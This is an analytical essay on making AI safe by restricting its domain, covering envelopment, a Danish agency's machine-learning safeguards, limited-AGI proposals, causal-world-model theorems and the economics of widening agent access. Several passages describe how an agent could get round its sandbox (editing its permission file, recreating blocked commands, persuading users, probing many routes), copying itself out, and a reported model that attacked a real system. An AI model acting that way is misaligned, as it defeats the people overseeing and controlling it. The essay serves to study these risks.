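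Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, turns Floridi's explanation of why machines succeed into a test of whether people should accept them. Robbins is concerned with opaque AI, such as a neural network that classifies moles as cancerous or harmless without giving reasons a doctor could follow. Robbins thinks people can do without those reasons if they know the system's training data, the boundaries it works within, the inputs it can receive, its function and its possible outputs.

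A system can be safe with unlimited inputs if its outputs are harmless. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, always produces a legal move. If someone connected it to security cameras around the world, it would play badly but hurt no one. A driverless car also receives endlessly varied inputs, but its outputs can kill people.

Robbins's favourable cases include Cortis, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. If it misses an arrest, Robbins argues, the caller is no worse off than without the program. That holds only if the call handler keeps listening as carefully as before. A handler who has learned to rely on the program might ask fewer questions.

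Robbins argues that deploying a machine is unethical when the envelope it needs is too difficult to build, as he believes it is for driverless cars on ordinary roads. Waymo's injury record is strong evidence against this rule, because a car with a partial envelope can hurt fewer people than the drivers it replaces. Robbins considered the objection that delay leads to deaths and replied that enveloped AI still has many other uses, such as reading X-rays or detecting fraud. But those uses don't help the people whose crashes driverless cars would have prevented.

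Robbins accepts that the test excludes general AI, because nobody could list its inputs, outputs or functions, and in 2019 dismissed general AI as "not even on the horizon". Companies now sell general-purpose agents to the public, so the case Robbins could set aside has become the most important one.

### The Danish Business Authority

The best-documented use of enveloping in an office is at the Danish Business Authority, a government agency with about 700 staff that registers companies and checks their accounts. For *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Asatiani, Malo and colleagues interviewed its data scientists and case workers and studied eight machine-learning projects.

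One project used a neural network to check whether documents had been signed. An outside evaluator gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, and the network classified it as a signed document. The agency then added a filter that admits only images of paper documents. Because the filter defines what is allowed, it should also block other kinds of images that nobody has tried yet, such as cats and landscapes.

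Asatiani and colleagues explain the filter with cybernetics researcher Ross Ashby's principle of requisite variety. In their version, a system's logic needs more possible states than the environment it works in. An organisation can therefore make the system more capable or, as the filter did, make its environment simpler.

The agency took other precautions. Its models do not learn while in use, so their behaviour changes only when staff retrain them. Case workers can adjust a model's threshold for flagging a document, or mute a model that is producing poor results. No customer-facing model makes a final decision, so if a company challenges its dissolution in court, the agency can present a decision that a person made.

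Staff therefore supply much of the judgement. One case worker recalled a wave of fraud among bakeries some years earlier. Other departments wanted a model that would find more cases exactly like those, but the same people had since moved into selling flowers or making computers. A model limited to the old pattern would have stayed within its operational design domain and missed them.

The study shows that an ordinary organisation can run opaque models this way, but it did not measure error rates or follow the effects over time. One of the researchers worked at the agency, which funded half of their doctorate. The human check worked because a case worker can see in seconds whether a page has a signature. Checking what an agent did over three days, across a dozen systems, could take longer than doing the job.

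### Safety without alignment

If people and barriers can catch a system's mistakes, its safety may not depend on whether it shares anyone's aims. Khlaaf argues that safety and alignment are separate questions and that AI developers have confused them. Khlaaf treats alignment as a system requirement, the engineering term for what a system should do for its users, because alignment concerns whether the system meets human intentions. Safety concerns the harm a system might do, including when it does what its makers intended.

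Khlaaf gives the example of a driverless car approaching a turn. The system requirement is that the car moves into the correct lane. The safety requirement is that it does not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that cut in sharply would meet the first requirement but break the second.

Aligning an agent with one person doesn't guarantee that it is safe for everyone else. Suppose a small manufacturer tells its invoice agent to pay every supplier as late as it can get away with. An agent that served its owner faithfully would do so, and a supplier short of cash might go out of business. A fixed rule to pay within 30 days would protect the supplier whatever the owner wanted.

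Khlaaf judges safety one intended application at a time, which requires a defined domain. An obvious objection is that a general agent is useful because it has no narrow domain. Suppose an office assistant does 300 kinds of task, and one person needs a week to assess each. Assessing them all would take that person about six years. The assistant might also carry information from one task to another, so assessors might have to check pairs of tasks too, and there are 44,850 of them.

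A general model can still have a narrow job. The invoice agent may run on a model that could also write poetry, but an assessor only needs to consider the mailbox, the suppliers and the bank. Narrowing the job works for companies that know what they want the agent to do, but not for a personal assistant whose owner wants it to handle whatever comes up.

Khlaaf's argument shows that alignment is not enough for safety, but it does not show that alignment is unnecessary. Even a narrow assessment covers only the hazards that someone listed, and a system's own judgement matters most when it meets a hazard nobody listed.

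### Proposals for limited AI

Some alignment researchers have proposed building limits into the AI itself. They have much more capable systems in mind, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea of a task-directed AGI. *Task AGI*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, defines it as one that follows a series of human orders, each of limited scope, whereas a "sovereign" pursues long-term goals on its own initiative. A task-directed AGI may be easier to make safe, partly because it can question its user before and during a task. The entry notes that asking helps only if the system recognises that a situation is ambiguous, which is much like noticing that it has left its operational design domain.

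An order has limited scope if a bounded amount of effort is enough to complete it, but this is harder to state precisely than it looks. Suppose an agent has to pay 40 invoices by five o'clock, and its instructions accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Paying them through the usual software qualifies, but so does first taking control of the company's whole network so that nothing can interrupt the payments. To rule out the second plan, the designers would need to add a penalty for side effects, which means deciding which effects count.

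*Limited AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a more general obstacle. More resources and ability help with almost any goal, so an agent will often have a reason to seek them, and its designers have to prevent this everywhere it arises. Designers also can't rely on leaving out a dangerous skill, because a general system can often derive it from its other abilities. For example, the networking and programming skills a model needs to repair a server include much of what it would need to attack one.

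Yudkowsky prefers a system that never searches for dangerous plans to one that finds them and then rejects them. Arbital's *Limited AGI*, read here in a copy on another site, treats limitation as part of corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that accepts correction and shutdown. On this view, an AI that keeps to its limits is already partly aligned, so limiting it makes the alignment problem smaller, but the designers still have to solve it.

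In the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with a bounded task, budget and time limit. Drexler argued that together they could do anything a single general agent could, including developing new services, without any of them pursuing its own goal in the wider world. A company might use one service to read invoices, another to match them to orders and a third to propose payments.

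The main objection is that customers want whole jobs done, and a single agent that keeps track of everything may do them better. In the invoice example, the service that reads invoices may not have access to last month's payments, and the service that proposes payments may never receive the original message. Having less information makes each service easier to control, but it also means they can miss a duplicate. Drexler replies that people can also design the connections between services and add a service that checks for duplicates. This works for problems they expect. Unexpected problems require a person or another AI with good judgement and a view of the whole process.

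Drexler was right that AI can be extremely capable at particular tasks without having lasting goals. But AI services are less separate than his report suggested, because developers now tend to build them from a few general models and connect them to tools. A service's boundaries come from how a company deploys it, and the company's staff can change those boundaries.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) discusses a system confined to science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Developers would train it only on abstract technical problems and use tools to inspect its internal workings and check that it was not considering anything else. It would learn little about people, so it should be much worse at deceiving them.

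Hubinger points out that a model that reasons only about problems inside its sandbox could still create another model that reasons about things outside it. The outputs may also be dangerous. A legal move in Go is harmless whatever the program's objective, but a new molecule may be poisonous even if the system that designed it had no information about humans. The proposal would also give up a great deal of capability, because the strongest AI systems in mathematics and science are general models trained on enormous amounts of human writing. Hubinger replies that a purely technical AI might still be useful enough to build. That may be true, but its developer would have to accept a weaker system while competitors trained theirs on unrestricted data.

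### What an agent has to know

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows more exactly what a wider domain demands of an agent. It proves that any agent that performs well across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, meaning a model of what causes what. The paper measures performance by regret, the gap between the agent's expected result and the best possible one. As regret approaches zero, the agent's model approaches the true one.

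An invented example shows why correlations are not enough. A taxi trains in a place where rain makes the road slippery 80% of the time and people always put up umbrellas when it rains, so it could learn to brake early whenever it sees umbrellas. Engineers then run a simulation in which it rains in every scene, but they artificially dry the road in 90% of them. Only 8% of the roads are slippery, and a taxi that follows umbrellas brakes early every time. It is right in 8% of scenes, while braking normally would be right in 92%. To avoid falling this far short of the best policy, the taxi has to take account of what makes a road slippery.

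The proof works by reading the causal model off the agent's choices. Let p be the probability that rain makes the road slippery, and suppose the engineers dry a share q of the roads. The taxi knows q but can't tell which roads they have dried. It earns one point for braking early on a slippery road or normally on a dry one. The chance of a slippery road is (1 − q)p, so the best choice switches from early to normal braking when (1 − q)p = ½. An observer who sees the taxi switch at q can calculate:

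p = 1 ÷ (2(1 − q))

If the taxi switches at q = 0.375, then p = 0.8. A taxi with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch between about 0.34 and 0.41, which puts p between 0.76 and 0.84. The full proof uses many such changes to find which variables affect which others, and how strongly. It assumes that the changes sometimes alter the best decision and that the decision does not itself affect the other variables that matter to the result.

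In 2025, Richens and other researchers proved a related result for agents that act over many steps and do affect their surroundings. An agent that can reliably achieve long and varied enough sequences of goals must contain a model that predicts the effects of its actions, and longer sequences require a more accurate model. An agent that only pursues the immediate result of its next action may not need one.

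This is encouraging up to a point for narrow domains. If umbrellas and wet roads always go together inside a fence, the taxi can use umbrellas to predict wet roads, and its engineers can build a simpler system. But a good record inside the fence is then no evidence that the taxi understands roads, and the shortcut could fail even there if a street-cleaning lorry wet the road on a dry day. The theorem also doesn't imply that a system with a narrow job has a narrow understanding, since the model behind the invoice agent learned about the world before the company gave it the job.

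The result also applies to an agent's decision whether to carry on or stop at the edge of its domain. An agent that decides correctly under many kinds of change must have an approximate causal model of whatever makes carrying on unsafe. A company can avoid this requirement when a simple instrument is enough, since a rain gauge works without a model of the weather. Where no such instrument is available, even a narrow task can require broad understanding, because the agent has to recognise when the task no longer makes sense.

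The theorem takes the agent's goal as given and measures regret against it. A burglar with an excellent causal model of alarms can break into many kinds of house. Similarly, the knowledge that lets an agent notice that it has left its domain would also help it get around the boundary if it wanted to. Even a perfect understanding of its surroundings would therefore not show that an agent can be trusted.

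### What restriction leaves to the system

Some people argue that restriction only moves the demand for alignment, because the system must still respect the limit, notice when it has left the domain and stop. This argument does not apply to systems that cannot leave their domain, such as a metro train in a tunnel.

| System | What holds the boundary | What the system itself must get right |
|---|---|---|
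| Metro train | Separate track and platform doors | Speed, spacing and stopping |
| Mine truck | Gates, GPS and controllers | The same, and recognising obstacles and slippery roads |
| Signature checker in Denmark | An image filter and a case worker | Classifying documents |
| Invoice agent | Payment software | Choosing sensibly among permitted payments and asking when unsure |
| Coding agent on its user's computer | Permission settings and a second AI | Keeping to limits it could get round, noticing when it has gone too far, and stopping |

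A system must meet greater demands when it can affect its own boundary. A coding agent may be able to edit the file that contains its permissions, write a program that does the same thing as a blocked command, or persuade its user to approve a restricted action. A stronger sandbox reduces these opportunities, but people have to build and check it, and the agent may become better than they are at finding flaws in it.

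Suppose a company runs an agent a million times a year, and one run in 10,000 has an accidental gap in its sandbox. If the agent uses the gap half the time, there will be about 50 incidents a year. If good training lowers that rate to 1%, there will be about one. The sandbox and this limited kind of alignment therefore multiply each other's effect, as exposure and judgement did in the harm formula.

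The multiplication assumes that the agent doesn't look for gaps. If each route out has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being open, an agent that tries 500 routes will find at least one open in about 5% of runs, nearly 500 times as often as an agent that tries one. A barrier that engineers tested with cooperative agents may therefore be much weaker against an agent with a strong reason to get out.

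Staying within a limit should still be easier than full alignment, because an agent can stay in its sandbox without knowing how to weigh its owner's interests against everyone else's. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related argument that the worst behaviour, such as sabotage or an AI copying itself to outside computers, would plainly violate almost any reasonable instruction. An AI that reliably follows instructions would avoid it, and developers can test the instructions thoroughly in advance. The essay acknowledges that some cases are subtler.

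Many of these subtler cases arise because limits need interpretation. Suppose the invoice agent may pay only approved suppliers, and one of them merges with another company and changes its name. Paying the new company may be what the owner wants, or it may send money to a fraudster. The agent doesn't have to resolve this, provided it recognises the doubt and asks. That takes less judgment than running the business, but the list of approved suppliers can't supply it.

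### Competence and aim

A system can fail in competence, when it lacks the perception, knowledge or skill to do better, or in aim, when it has them but pursues the wrong thing. A truck that does not detect a wet road fails in competence, while an agent that recognises that its target is a real system and attacks it anyway fails in aim.

Engineers can often tell a failure of competence from a failure of aim by giving the system better information. If its behaviour improves, the problem was probably competence. In Anthropic's replays, clearer evidence changed Mythos 5's descriptions of its surroundings much more than its actions, which suggests the problem was its aim. The distinction is less clear when designers set the wrong priorities, as in one of Waymo's two explanations for its freeway incidents. The software may have recognised the construction zone and given it too low a priority, but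 it was not acting to get around a restriction.

A truck that can't detect moisture will not search for a wet road, so keeping it off wet roads deals with the fault. But an agent with the wrong aim may treat a boundary as an obstacle to its goal, so restriction is least reliable for the failures that alignment is supposed to prevent.

Alignment failures are harder to contain when a company runs many copies of the same AI agent. Khlaaf contrasts hardware, whose parts fail at random as they wear out, with software, whose failures come from its design. Two spare pumps rarely break on the same day, but copies of one agent will tend to make the same choice when they meet the same kind of gap in their sandboxes. If a company runs a thousand copies in identical sandboxes and one exploits a gap, it can't count on the others to behave differently.

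Predicting these choices from past behaviour is also difficult. In another 2025 paper, Alexis Bellot, Richens and Everitt calculated how well an observer can predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment from its behaviour in old ones. Even if the observer knows that the agent acts on a model of the world, different models can fit the same past behaviour and lead to different choices elsewhere. An agent that has always behaved well inside a narrow domain could therefore still behave badly outside it.

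### The pull towards wider domains

A closed environment can be good business in itself. Rio Tinto's trucks became more productive when the company kept most other vehicles away from them, and Hong and colleagues found that some agents completed more tasks with enforced checks than without. But closed environments are expensive. Outside observers estimate that Rio Tinto's automation in the Pilbara cost several billion dollars. Rio Tinto also controls its land, roads and timetable. A robotaxi company can't fence off a city, so it can usually grow only by allowing its cars to do more.

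Agent companies have a similar incentive to widen an agent's domain. Suppose a business has 1,000 office tasks a month, of which an agent with a narrow domain can complete 600 and one with wider access can complete 950. If each completed task saves £20, widening the domain saves another £7,000 a month. Suppose the wider access also brings a chance of a disaster costing £2 million. If that chance is 1 in 500 each month, the expected cost is £4,000, so widening saves money on average. If it is 1 in 200, the expected cost is £10,000, so widening loses money on average.

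The business will find it very hard to tell which case it is in. After two years with the wider domain, the probability that it has had no disaster is about 95% in the first case and 89% in the second. The savings appear in the accounts every month, but the risk usually leaves no trace until the loss occurs, so managers who learn only from experience will tend to widen the domain in both cases.

A business may widen the domain even if it knows the odds of a loss. If widening saves it £7,000 a month but brings a 1 in 200 chance each month of a £2 million loss, the total expected loss is £10,000 a month, which is £3,000 more than the saving. But if customers and suppliers would bear half the loss, the business's own expected loss is only £5,000 a month, so it still gains £2,000 a month by widening the domain.
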